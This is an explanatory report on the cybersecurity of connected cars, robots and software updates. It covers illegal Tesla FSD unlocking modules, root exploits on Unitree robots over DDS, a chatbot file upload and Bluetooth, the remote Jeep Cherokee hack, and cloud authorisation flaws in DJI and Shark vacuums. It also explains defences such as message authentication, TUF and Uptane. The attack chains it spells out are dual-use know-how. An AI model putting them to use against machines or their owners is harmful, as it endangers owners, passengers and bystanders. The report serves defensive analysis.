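Tesla responded through the cars' wireless connection. Owners in Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey reported that Tesla woke their cars remotely, detected the module and removed FSD, leaving only the basic Autopilot. Tesla permanently banned some Chinese owners from FSD even though they had paid for it. It also claimed in emails to owners that they were "100% liable for any accident that occurs" while using such a device. Electrek thought Tesla was right to disable the modules but worried that a carmaker can withdraw a paid feature without the owner's consent.

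On 31 March 2026, South Korea's transport ministry warned Tesla owners that unlocking FSD was illegal, after Tesla Korea had reported a software vulnerability to it as a cybersecurity threat. DigitalToday reported that the ministry relied on two articles of the Motor Vehicle Management Act. Under one, a car with unlocked FSD doesn't meet the safety standards and nobody may drive it. The other forbids changing software in ways that could affect a car's safe operation. The maximum penalty is two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won, about $13,200.

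US-built Model S and Model X cars and the Cybertruck may use FSD in Korea because a trade agreement exempts cars that meet American standards from Korean certification. The Chinese-built Model 3 and Model Y have no such exemption. Neither the Model S nor the Model Y has passed Korean certification for FSD, so the ban alone is weak evidence that FSD is more dangerous in a Model Y. The module seems a better reason for concern, because it puts an unapproved device on a network that accepts every message as genuine. Tesla similarly warned that outsiders might exploit the modules.

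The Investor's *Only 2.4% of vehicles eligible, as 85 illegal activation attempts recorded* reports that only 2.4% of the Teslas in the country were eligible. Kim Pil-su, a professor of automotive engineering, told the paper that US-built Teslas cost roughly 20 million won more than Chinese-built ones, and that FSD cost another 8 to 9 million. He said some drivers wanted the feature without paying either amount. That can't be everyone's motive, because Electrek found that some owners of Chinese-built cars had already paid over $6,000 for a package they couldn't use.

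The remote shutdowns appear to have worked, though not completely. The Asia Business Daily's *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request* reported on 23 April that attempts had fallen sharply that month, but some cars still showed them. The ministry asked the police to investigate.

### The Seoul investigation

On 27 October the Seoul police announced that they had identified 80 suspects. Loynds (2026), in *South Korea Is Cracking Down On Tesla Users Using This Dangerous Mod*, reported this as 80 arrests and traced the unlocking program to a Dutch developer who had published it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Seoul Shinmun's *테슬라 ‘FSD’ 비인가 장치에 불법 제작까지…80명 무더기 송치* (2026) instead reported that police had referred 80 people to prosecutors and seized 21 devices. Edaily's *테슬라 'FSD', 인증 없이 켰다…80명 무더기 '적발'* (2026) used *geomgeo* as well, a word often translated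 as "arrest" that Korean police also use for suspects they never detain.

The police most likely referred the drivers to prosecutors without holding them in custody. *Schwarzfahrer 🚗 Tesla-Fahrer knacken Full-Self-Driving-Sperre* (2026), a report on the German website Smarthome-Kompass, says the drivers were referred without arrest. The site writes its news with AI tools and drew on other outlets, so the report is a weak source by itself, but it fits the Korean wording.

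Some suspects bought their devices in Europe or China. Others built their own, including an IT worker who used open-source code from GitHub. IT之家's *80名特斯拉韩国车主因非法破解激活FSD而被移送检方，查扣21台设备* (2026), which relays reports from two Korean news agencies, adds that suspects exchanged advice online about keeping the car from recording what they had done. The police have not explained how the seized devices work. Smarthome-Kompass notes that observers inferred the CAN connection from a photograph, though the inference matches Electrek's general description of the modules.

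The police warned that unlocked FSD might misread the road or act against the driver's intentions, but nobody has publicly linked an accident to it. OECD's *Tesla FSD Under Scrutiny* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, recorded no harm from unlocking FSD in Korea as of March. In October, Smarthome-Kompass also reported no known accidents, crediting the police in one place and Electrek in another. With fewer than a hundred known cases, a few months without an accident is weak evidence of safety, and crash investigators could miss the cause if the driver had kept the unlocking out of the logs. A later database entry, OECD's *Illegal Activation of Tesla FSD AI System in South Korea*, attributes "significant harm" to the 85 recorded cases but names no injury. That text was written by software and probably presents a risk as harm that had already happened.

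In each case the owner made the change, but it still counts as a breach because owning the car did not give them permission to use the feature. Most car security assumes that the owner wants it to work, whereas these owners wanted to defeat it and had the keys, a private garage and as much time as they liked. They also put passengers and other road users at risk without their agreement, which complicates the question of who should pay for an accident.

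### Taking over a robot from nearby

Robots also have internal networks. The Unitree Go2, the robot dog that BT6 manipulated with speech and a QR code, uses DDS (Data Distribution Service). A program publishes messages on a topic, and every program subscribed to that topic receives them. As on a CAN bus, a receiver cannot verify who sent a message unless the maker adds security features.

The researchers Olivier Laflamme and Ruikai bought a Unitree Go2 robot in October 2025 and found a serious flaw two days after it arrived. The robot accepted programs sent through DDS without requiring a password and ran them as root, so anyone able to send messages on its network could take control. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) explains that the attack failed on newer firmware because Unitree had hidden the relevant DDS topics. The researchers then reached the same code through the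 phone app by altering ready-made actions stored on the phone.

In both attacks, the planted program ran when someone, possibly the owner, pressed an assigned button on the robot's handheld controller. Laflamme points out that this made the attack persistent, since the program stayed in place and ran again with the next press.

On 27 August 2026 Laflamme published a second write-up, "UniBLEed", about Unitree's G1 humanoid robot. He had found two ways to gain root on the computer that controls its movement. One uses the robot's chatbot, which lets users upload documents and barely checked where it saved them. According to *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026), an attacker needs a network cable or a connection to the robot's own Wi-Fi to carry out this attack.

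The other attack starts over Bluetooth and doesn't require the owner to approve a pairing. The robot would give any nearby device an encrypted copy of its secret key, which only Unitree's servers could decrypt. But The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the servers decrypted it for anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking that the account belonged to the robot's owner. With the key, Laflamme could use the robot's Wi-Fi setup commands, where a programming error gave him root access.

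| Route | Where the attacker starts | Affected firmware | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, internal messages | The robot's network | V1.1.7 to V1.1.9, and V1.1.11 on the EDU edition | Unitree will probably leave it open on the EDU edition |
| Go2, phone app | Actions stored in the app | V1.1.7 to V1.1.11 | Unitree released a patch in V1.1.13 in February 2026 |
| G1 EDU, chatbot | A cable or the robot's Wi-Fi | Probably up to 1.5.2, since the Bluetooth demonstration used this flaw too | No confirmed firmware fix as of late August 2026 |
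| G1 EDU, Bluetooth | Bluetooth range | Up to 1.5.2 | Unitree added an ownership check on its servers in July 2026, with no confirmed firmware fix as of late August |

These are disclosed flaws with working demonstrations, and Laflamme attacked only robots available to him for research. His list of Go2 versions isn't exhaustive. The title of his G1 write-up refers to any G1 within Bluetooth range, but VulnCheck's advisory, *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, lists only the EDU edition and rates the severity at 7.7 out of 10.

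Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes Laflamme as saying that an attacker with this control could spy through the camera and microphone, replace the AI models that process images, tamper with movement, and turn off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). Laflamme presents these as possibilities, not as tests that were carried out. Several would change the robot's features in ways an owner might notice only after an accident.

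A hijacked G1 can also attack others within Bluetooth range. Laflamme tried this with two robots in one room, so it's hard to estimate how far an attack would spread through a warehouse. The server check added in July stopped the demonstrated attack, because an attacker now needs either an account linked to the target robot or the robot's key. Keys collected before July might still work, and a former user whose account is still linked to the robot would presumably pass the check.

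In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a similar flaw in the same kind of Bluetooth setup on Unitree robots, described in IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. It affected two robot dogs, the Go2 and the B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and the H1, and an attack could spread from robot to robot. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the robots shared built-in secret keys, so a key taken from one worked on others. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, the official US record of the flaw, attributes its presence in several models to their shared firmware. In the 2026 attack, each robot had its own key, which should have been safer, but Unitree's servers would decrypt it for a stranger.

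### A plug that carries data

Electric car charging cables often carry data as well as electricity, because the car and the charger have to agree on how much current to supply. At the Pwn2Own Automotive hacking contest in Tokyo in January 2025, the French security company Synacktiv took over a Tesla Wall Connector, a home charger, through the plug that normally goes into the car. Synacktiv built equipment that imitated a Tesla, used the cable to install an older version of the charger's firmware, and exploited a flaw in that version.

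A charger like this contains no AI, but it is often connected to the household's Wi-Fi, and an attacker who hijacked it could use it to attack other devices on that network, including a home robot. Many chargers are also mounted on an outside wall or in a shared garage, where a passer-by can reach the plug.

### Does physical access limit the risk?

An attacker who uses a port has to stand next to each machine, so they may be seen and can reach far fewer machines than one who breaks into the maker's servers. Some people see little reason to worry about ports, because a person who can get at a car's wiring could also cut its brake hose. But a changed setting can be harder to notice than a cut hose, which usually leaves fluid on the ground and a warning light on the dashboard. The change may leave no visible trace, and it can take effect weeks later.

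Locking a robot away gives less protection against an attacker who can use radio. Bluetooth passes through doors and thin walls, so someone in a corridor or a parked van may be close enough to attack a robot in a locked laboratory. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that, according to a new database, attackers can exploit most known robot weaknesses without touching the machine. The database covers flaws that researchers have found, which may differ from those that criminals would use.

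Shared machines have a different problem, because many people have a legitimate reason to be alone with them. In a hypothetical case where 500 people hire a car during its life and each has a one in 10,000 chance of tampering with it, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9% (1 − 0.9999^500), compared with 0.01% for a car with a single driver. Whoever hires the car next has no way of knowing what the previous driver plugged in. Workshops, car parks with attendants and university robot laboratories have a milder version of this problem.

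Accessories may matter most, since they let an attacker reach many vehicles without going near any of them. Owners buy the €500 Tesla module and install it themselves. If its seller had hidden a second function in it, or a criminal had tampered with the stock, every customer would have installed a compromised module. Nobody has reported this with the Tesla modules.

An accessory with its own network connection can also let attackers reach a port from far away. In 2015, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, sent text messages to a tracking device plugged into a Corvette's diagnostic socket, of the kind that insurers give to customers. The messages let them apply and disable the car's brakes at low speed. The need for physical access is therefore an obstacle to a stranger attacking a particular private car, but a much smaller one when the owner can be persuaded to buy the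 device.

### Defences and what they cost

CAN has no built-in way to prove where a message came from, but message authentication can add one. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses the key, the message and a counter to compute a short code, which it attaches to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. The counter lets the receiver reject a valid message that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

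The main drawback of message authentication on classic CAN is the space it takes. One common profile of SecOC, the car industry's standard for authentication, adds three bytes of authentication code and one byte of the counter. These take up half of the eight bytes available, so a unit that used to fill its messages now has to send twice as many. CAN FD, a newer version of the bus, allows 64 bytes, so the same four bytes take up only about 6% of the space.

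A three-byte code has 2^24 possible values, or about 16.8 million. An attacker who tried 100 random codes a second would need about 47 hours on average to get one false message accepted, and the failed attempts would be easy to notice.

The maker has to install the keys in each unit and protect them there. A workshop that replaces a unit has to give the new one the right keys, a requirement that can shut out independent garages. Authentication also can't prevent a device from blocking the bus with high-priority messages. It offers little protection once an attacker has root access to a unit that holds the keys, because that unit can then produce valid codes for false messages.

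A gateway is a computer that sits between two networks and passes on only approved messages. In a car, it can let a workshop read fault codes through the diagnostic socket while blocking commands to the brakes, and it can keep a hijacked infotainment system from reaching the steering. It also adds a part, a small delay and a list of rules that engineers have to maintain and extend for each new feature that connects the two networks. When Fiat Chrysler began fitting gateways around 2018, independent mechanics had to register their diagnostic tools to do some routine jobs. A gateway cannot block a device connected directly to the network it protects, such as the one thieves attached behind the headlight.

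For a feature lock like Tesla's, signed settings would probably help most. The maker puts the list of permitted features and the car's serial number in a digitally signed file. The signature shows that the holder of a particular cryptographic key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. The driving computer checks the signature before it turns a feature on and ignores any other message about what the car may do. Someone with a module on the CAN bus would then have to break into the driving computer itself, which is possible but much harder than plugging in a module.

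The computer must also reject outdated files. Otherwise an attacker can restore an old but genuine one, much as Synacktiv did with the charger's firmware. But signed settings make the owner depend on the maker for every legitimate change, including those needed when the car moves to another country or gets a replacement computer. If the maker goes out of business, there may be nobody who can sign a new file.

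Some fixes take much less work. Unitree added its ownership check by changing only its servers, within about two months of Laflamme's report. Robots could also require someone to press a button on the robot's body before Bluetooth setup, which would take the owner a few seconds and block attackers who are within radio range but can't reach the robot.

The message flaw is harder to fix in the Go2's EDU edition, because the people who buy it want to send it their own programs. Laflamme expects Unitree to leave the flaw open in that edition for this reason. A password for each laboratory would stop strangers but not students, and it would add work whenever someone connects a new program. Until Unitree offers such passwords, a university can keep the robot on a separate network, though anyone who joins that network could still control it.

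## Remote links and the maker's servers

An attacker with a Bluetooth radio can reach only the few robots nearby. Most connected products also keep a permanent link to their maker's servers, and an attacker who gets in through that link may reach every unit the maker has sold. The best-documented attack over a remote link is a 2015 demonstration on a Jeep. In 2026, researchers reported flaws in the servers of two robot-vacuum makers that let one customer control other people's machines. None of these cases has any known victims.

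### What travels over the link

A home router normally blocks connections that start from outside. A robot vacuum therefore opens a connection to its maker's server and maintains it, so the server can send it a command at any time. When the owner presses "start" on a phone, the command usually goes through the server, even if the phone and the vacuum are in the same room.

Telemetry is the stream of readings that a device sends about itself to its maker's servers. The Romo, a robot vacuum from the Chinese drone maker DJI, sent a message every three seconds with its serial number and the rooms it was cleaning, according to The Verge's report *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* (2026). Other devices report faults, battery levels or maps.

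Some commands come from the maker rather than the owner. daily.dev's *The Day My Smart Vacuum Turned Against Me* summarises an engineer's account of a maker that remotely disabled his vacuum after he blocked its telemetry. This summary is second-hand and rests on one person's investigation, but Tesla's remote removal of Full Self-Driving shows that some makers can disable features remotely.

A server should make two checks before it passes on a command. Authentication establishes who is sending it. A device identifies itself with a certificate, a file that ties its identity to a secret key, and a phone app uses a token it received at login. Authorisation establishes what the sender may do. The server checks whether the account owns the vacuum and whether owners may give this kind of command, so a genuine token shouldn't let someone control another person's vacuum.

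### The Jeep Cherokee experiment

In 2010, researchers from two American universities showed that they could stop a car's engine and affect its brakes by sending messages on its CAN bus. Critics objected that the attack required physical access to the car. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek met the same objection after they attacked a Ford and a Toyota from inside, so they set out to attack a car remotely. They chose a 2014 Jeep Cherokee because it had a large attack surface, a simple internal network, and features such as automatic parking, which requires the steering to accept commands from a computer.

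*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) documents every link from the mobile network to the Jeep's wheels. The Jeep was not a learning system and the attack did not involve AI, but a driverless car has the same kinds of link.

The attack began at the entertainment unit, which ran a service for passing requests between its own programs. The service also accepted requests from outside, without a password. The researchers first reached it over the car's Wi-Fi, which had a range of about 32 metres. They then tried the mobile network of Sprint, the car's carrier. They bought small home base stations because they expected Sprint to block traffic between its customers' devices elsewhere on the network, but it did not. Any device on Sprint's network could reach any other in the country, and Valasek connected from Pittsburgh to the Jeep in St. Louis.

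This gave them full control of the entertainment unit's main chip, which let them operate the radio and air conditioning and read the car's location. The main chip could not send messages on the CAN bus, but it could install new firmware on a second chip that could, because the second chip did not check for a digital signature. The researchers altered that firmware to relay any message they liked, and they found a way to install it without the USB stick that an update normally required. They spent several weeks working out how the second chip operated. The installation itself took about 25 seconds and restarted the unit, which a driver might have noticed.

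The researchers still had to find messages that would control the brakes and steering. Mechanics use diagnostic messages to test a car, but most of the Jeep's control units ignored these above 5 to 10 miles per hour. Below that speed, the researchers could shut off the engine or disable the brakes. Steering was harder because the parking-assistance unit kept sending its own messages, and the car switched parking assistance off when messages conflicted. The researchers therefore silenced that unit with a diagnostic message before sending their own commands, so this attack also worked only at low speed. The Toyota had been easier to control because it acted on whichever message arrived more often.

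The FBI's 2016 public notice, *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, listed the door locks, turn signals, rev counter and radio among the features the researchers could manipulate at any speed. The list omits the transmission, which they disabled while a reporter was driving on an interstate. Schneier (2015), in *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving*, quotes the reporter's account of narrowly escaping a lorry and rolling down an exit ramp, where he restored the transmission by turning the ignition off and on. A car that can't accelerate in fast traffic is dangerous even if its brakes and steering work, so the low-speed rule left a serious risk.

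An attacker needed a device on Sprint's network and the car's current network address, which changed whenever the car restarted. Choosing a car at random was easy, but finding a particular one quickly could have required a few hundred devices searching at once.

Valasek and Miller estimated the number of vulnerable vehicles with a method that biologists use to count animals. One search found 2,695 vehicles, only 21 of them twice. Few repeats imply a large population, and they estimated between 292,000 and 471,000 vehicles. The eventual recall covered 1.4 million. The method underestimates a population when some members are easier to find than others, which is probably true of cars, since some are on the road far more than others.

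### The recall

The maker already knew about the open service. FCA US (2015), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, wrote in a chronology for the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that an outside tester had found the vulnerability in January 2014. The company began closing it in new cars that July, but owners of older cars did not get an update until 16 July 2015, five days before the reporter's article appeared. Sprint blocked the long-range route nationwide on 23 July, after a successful test in one market the day before.

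FCA US decided that the vulnerability was not legally a defect, and said it knew of no unauthorised remote access to its vehicles outside research. It still recalled the cars because NHTSA had asked it to. According to the FBI notice, NHTSA considered the risk unreasonable because attackers could reach critical controls in a huge number of vehicles and the researchers were about to publish most of their work. Sprint's block also left the short-range vulnerabilities in place.

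NHTSA then looked for victims by reviewing 30 complaints and field reports in which owners suspected hacking, according to its closing summary, reproduced in *Chrysler Defect Investigation RQ15004*. Of these, 26 were made after the article came out. Most concerned features such as the radio or air conditioning, and NHTSA confirmed none as hacking. Complaints are a poor way to detect a careful attacker, but a large campaign against brakes or steering would probably have shown up in them.

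### Vacuums that obeyed strangers

In February 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved he owned the vacuum. Fortune (2026) reported that the servers accepted this token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched live video, listened through microphones and compiled floor plans of strangers' homes, but he reported the flaw instead.

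A larger case followed in July, when a researcher who publishes as tokay0 took apart a Shark vacuum he owned and extracted its certificate through a debugging connection. Shark's vacuums communicate through Amazon's cloud, which keeps a document for each device with its settings and waiting commands. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares this document to a private inbox. The certificate should have given access only to that vacuum's document, but SharkNinja, the maker, had set the permissions so broadly that it also opened those of other Shark devices in the same Amazon region, one of the areas into which Amazon divides its data centres.

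*Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes the security tester Edwin Shuttleworth, who called the vulnerability "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". The server correctly verified that the certificate belonged to a real vacuum, but then let that vacuum send commands to other vacuums.

A second weakness made the first much worse: the vacuum ran text from one field in the document as a command with root privileges. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* describes how tokay0 used the certificate from his first vacuum to take over another model he had bought. He watched live video from its camera and could drive it around. The machines he tested also stored Wi-Fi passwords without encryption. An attacker with this access could have changed a vacuum's programs as well as spied through it.

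During 24 hours in one region, tokay0 saw 1,517,605 different Shark serial numbers. About 44% of these devices (673,816) gave a response associated with the command feature. He didn't try to control any of them, so this is an estimate of how many were reachable. The true number could be lower if some would have rejected the command, or higher because he watched only one region. CyberInsider adds that a Shark vacuum with older firmware had stricter permissions. So SharkNinja may have introduced the mistake later, when it changed how it issued certificates.

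According to tokay0, he reported the flaw on 1 March and SharkNinja acknowledged it on 12 March. In July the company promised to give a completion date by the 10th but didn't, and he published his findings on the 13th without releasing the attack code. SharkNinja fixed the flaw on 20 July and said it had been "completely addressed". Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Outsiders can't confirm whether anyone did, because the records of past commands would be on the company's cloud account.

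### Why a shared server changes the risk

Suppose that a maker has sold 100,000 robots and that each has a probability of 0.001 of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the average is 100,000 × 0.001 = 100 a year. The standard deviation, which measures the usual spread around the average, is

√(100,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 10

so nearly every year brings between 70 and 130 failures. Now suppose that the robots can fail only through a server they all share, again with a probability of 0.001 a year. In 999 years out of a thousand nothing happens, and in the remaining year all 100,000 fail. The average is still 100.

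| Arrangement | Average failures a year | Chance of a year with none | A bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 100 | Practically zero | About 130 |
| One shared server | 100 | 99.9% | 100,000 |
| Ten independent servers with 10,000 robots each | 100 | 99.0% | 10,000 |

A repair service that can handle 100 broken robots a year can't handle 100,000 in one night. The difference is even greater with cars, because 100,000 stalling in the same hour could block the roads that ambulances need.

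Real fleets fall somewhere between the first two rows. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two robots, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) for N robots with failure probability p is

Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

A shared weakness that gives ρ = 0.001 would be almost impossible to notice by comparing two robots, but in a fleet this large it raises the standard deviation from 10 to about 100.

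A maker can also learn very little about the risk of a shared server from a clean record. Even if the probability of failure were 0.05 a year, fifty times the figure above, the maker would have a 60% chance of ten years without an incident (0.95^10).

A maker's server and a single robot vacuum probably aren't equally likely to be breached. A server that controls 100,000 robots is worth months of an attacker's time, while a single vacuum usually isn't. But a maker can pay specialists to guard one server, which it can't do for every customer's home.

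Splitting the fleet, as in the table's last row, limits the damage only if the parts fail separately. The Shark certificate worked in only one Amazon region, which limited an attacker's access. But if SharkNinja had copied the same permissions to its other regions, an attacker could have reached the whole fleet with one vacuum from each region.

### The case for keeping the link

A shared server can spread a repair as quickly as a failure. SharkNinja corrected its permissions in the cloud, so owners did not have to install anything. Tatar (2026) reports in *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* that DJI sent out its patches automatically.

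The Jeep recall shows how slow it is to repair cars when the fix can't be sent remotely. Fiat Chrysler had to post USB sticks to owners, who could also download the update or visit a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) records 537,305 repaired vehicles by late October 2015, 38% of those recalled, and 68% by the end of January 2016. The share had reached 98.6% by July 2017, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). That is a good result for a recall, but it took two years, while Sprint's block took about two days. The FBI also warned that criminals could send owners USB sticks with malicious software.

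The remote link allows a quick repair but does not guarantee one. SharkNinja needed no access to anyone's home, yet its repair came 20 weeks after the first report. Robot makers in general seem slow to fix flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 127 of 255 robot flaws (50%) in the new database of robot weaknesses had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software.

Some buyers now prefer vacuums that work offline. A flaw in the maker's cloud can't affect these machines, but their owners can't start them remotely and have to install any software fix by hand. A sensible compromise would be a robot that cleans without the server and connects only for updates and for features the owner has turned on.

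### Keys, permissions and local limits

Each device needs its own secret key so that the maker can cancel a stolen key without disconnecting other devices. The Unitree robots shared one key. Ecovacs, which makes robot vacuums, also used a shared key for its Bluetooth messages, according to a record at GCVE (2025), a public database of security flaws.

Separate certificates were not enough to protect Shark's vacuums, so the server must also check authorisation for every command. It should refuse a command unless a rule specifically allows that sender to send that kind of command to that device. This requires an accurate record of who owns each robot. People sell robots, share them with relatives and lend them to technicians, and if the record is wrong, the server will either refuse the rightful owner or accept commands from the previous one. Makers can also limit the commands a device accepts.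 Had the Shark vacuums accepted only a fixed set such as "start", "stop" and "return to dock", the same stolen certificate would have done much less harm.

Checks made by the server don't help once an attacker controls it. One solution is for the owner's phone to sign each command with a key that the server never has, and for the robot to verify the signature itself. The server then only relays commands and can't forge them, but an owner who loses the phone may have to set up the robot from scratch.

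The other safeguard is a limit inside the machine that no remote command can remove. The Jeep, for example, had a rule against diagnostic messages at speed, which kept the researchers, Valasek and Miller, from disabling the brakes on a motorway. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, judged that the cars' safety systems mitigated the attack but did not completely prevent it. Valasek and Miller pointed out that an attacker might get past the rule by forging the speed reading it depended on.

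A limit on what a robot can do is stronger if it uses its own sensor or no software. A robot vacuum can have a shutter over its camera and a bumper switch that cuts power to the wheels. Larger robots need a stop button on the body for the same reason. Spanish researchers found that an attacker on the local network can cut off the operator of the Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces, and keep them from regaining control. A button wired to the motors would still stop the robot, though the robot might fall over.

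A limit stored in software gives little protection if the server can replace that software, just as the Jeep's attackers replaced the firmware of the chip that separated them from the brakes. The maker can instead put the limit in a part that accepts changes only when somebody is standing at the machine. But if the limit is faulty, every owner will need a visit from a technician or a USB stick in the post.

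## Software updates and the code they bring in

An attacker who can send a home robot an update doesn't need a flaw in its remote commands, because an update can replace the program that checks them. Many products now receive updates over the air, meaning through a wireless connection. Updates also bring in code that the maker did not write. Most programs have dependencies, pieces of outside software that they need and developers' tools usually download automatically. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches victims through a supplier's product or update. Criminals carried out several of these attacks in 2026 against software used by AI developers, so the evidence in this section comes largely from real attacks.

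### The CrowdStrike failure

A faulty update can do great damage without any attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent one to Falcon, a program that looks for signs of attack on Windows computers. The update's new detection settings required 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so when it tried to read the missing input from an invalid place in memory, the whole computer crashed.

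CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update had disabled 8.5 million computers by then. Many crashed again at every restart, before they could download a corrected file, so technicians had to delete the faulty one by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

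Some customers had chosen to run an older release of Falcon so that others would find any faults first. That choice applied to the program but not to its detection settings, so the faulty file reached them too. An AI product could have the same gap if its maker tests new programs carefully but sends out changes to the model's standing instructions at once.

CrowdStrike's faulty update shows how far and how fast an update can spread. It is less useful for predicting what an attacker would do, because people noticed the malfunction within minutes. A change to features that left the 8.5 million computers running normally could have gone undetected for much longer.

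### From the build to the robot

A secure update starts on a build server, which collects the maker's source code and its dependencies and turns them into a file that the robot can run. The maker then signs the file. A signing program computes the file's hash, a short number that is different, in practice, for any two different files, and combines it with a private key that only the maker has:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the file)

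The maker publishes the file and the signature on a download server. The robot fetches both, computes the hash of the file it received, and runs a second calculation:

Verify(public key, hash of the received file, signature)

The robot leaves the factory with the public key, which can check signatures but not create them. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and the check fails. An attacker who controls the download server therefore can't alter an update unnoticed. The Jeep's second chip lacked this check, so Valasek and Miller could put their own firmware on it.

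Many devices can hold two copies of their software. The device installs an update in the spare copy, restarts from it, and returns to the old copy if the new one doesn't work. But going back to an old version can help an attacker, as it helped Synacktiv with Tesla's home charger. A common compromise is for the device to store the lowest version number it will accept and raise that number only after the new version has run properly. If the maker later wants to bring back the old code, it has to sign that code again under a higher number.

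A signature proves that the key's holder approved the file, but not that the code is harmless. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders changed a network-management program while SolarWinds' own system was building it. The company then signed the result, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. A valid signature also doesn't show whether a newer version exists or whether the file works with the robot's other software.

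### How The Update Framework limits the damage

In 2010, Justin Samuel, Justin Cappos and colleagues published The Update Framework (TUF), a design for software update systems. They assumed that attackers would sometimes steal a key or take over a download server, and tried to limit what the attackers could then do. TUF divides signing among four roles with separate keys.

| Role | What its keys sign | Where the keys usually are |
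|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline, with several people |
| Targets | The hash and size of each update file | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all the current targets lists | Often on a server |
| Timestamp | A short statement of which snapshot is the latest | On a server |

The timestamp expires quickly, perhaps after a day, so a server has to keep signing new ones. This makes the timestamp key the easiest to steal, but it is also the least powerful because it can't approve any software.

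Suppose separate teams write the home robot's vision and motor software, each with its own targets list. On 1 June the maker publishes snapshot 40, which names vision list 12 and motor list 7. A week later the maker repairs a flaw and publishes snapshot 41, which names vision list 13 and motor list 8. The new versions work only with each other. An attacker has taken over the download server and tries four attacks.

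| Attack | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Replaying vision list 12 to a robot that has list 13 | The robot remembers the number 13 and rejects anything lower |
| Withholding the repair by sending only the files from 1 June | The old timestamp expires within a day, and the robot can warn its owner |
| Combining vision list 13 with motor list 7 | Snapshot 41 names motor list 8, so the robot rejects the pair |
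| Signing malicious software with one stolen targets key | The robot requires signatures from two different targets keys |

Expiry dates let a robot detect that someone is withholding an update, but they can't make the update arrive. They also depend on the robot's clock, so an attacker who can set it back can make an old timestamp look current. An attacker who also steals the timestamp key can keep presenting snapshot 40 as the latest to robots that haven't seen 41, until snapshot 40 itself expires.

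The last row of the table relies on a threshold, a minimum number of signatures. If each of three keys independently has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, and any two are enough to sign, the chance that an attacker gets at least two is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

compared with 2% for a single key. Requiring all three would lower this to 0.0008%, but the maker would then be unable to sign anything if it lost one key. With a 2% chance of losing each, that would happen in about 5.9% of years. Two out of three is a sensible middle course. The calculation fails if all the keys are on one server, because an intruder there can take them together.

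When someone steals a key, the people who hold the root keys sign a new list without it, and robots stop accepting the stolen key. If there were only a single permanent key, the maker could replace it only by some route that the thief couldn't also use.

### Uptane and the parts of a car

Cars are harder to update because their control units come from different suppliers, and some lack the computing power to check a long series of signatures. Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and Southwest Research Institute released Uptane, a version of TUF for vehicles, in 2017.

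Uptane has two sources of signed lists. The image repository lists all the software the carmaker and its suppliers have approved, and its most important keys stay offline. The director, an online service, keeps a record of the parts in each car and signs a separate list of what that car should install. The car reports its current software to the director in signed messages. One of the car's more powerful units, the primary, downloads the updates and distributes them to the others.

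A unit that makes the full check installs a file only if the director and the image repository both list it with the same hash. An attacker who takes over the director can therefore make a brake unit install only files that are already in the image repository. The attacker could still choose a harmful combination of genuine files, such as new brake software with steering software from a different release. The least powerful units check only the director's list and rely on the primary to check the rest.

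TUF and Uptane both protect a file between the people who sign it and the machine that installs it. If those people sign a harmful build, it will pass every check and the machine will install it. Most of the attacks of 2026 began at an earlier stage, in the systems that build and publish software.

### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call language models from many companies in the same way. Organisations can also run it as a gateway, a server that handles all their requests to models. Developers usually get it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates that people and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week.

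LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, a scanner that searches software for known security flaws. The criminal group TeamPCP had compromised Trivy. According to Datadog Security Labs, the group's campaign also passed through npm (the main store for JavaScript packages) and the security company Checkmarx before it reached PyPI.

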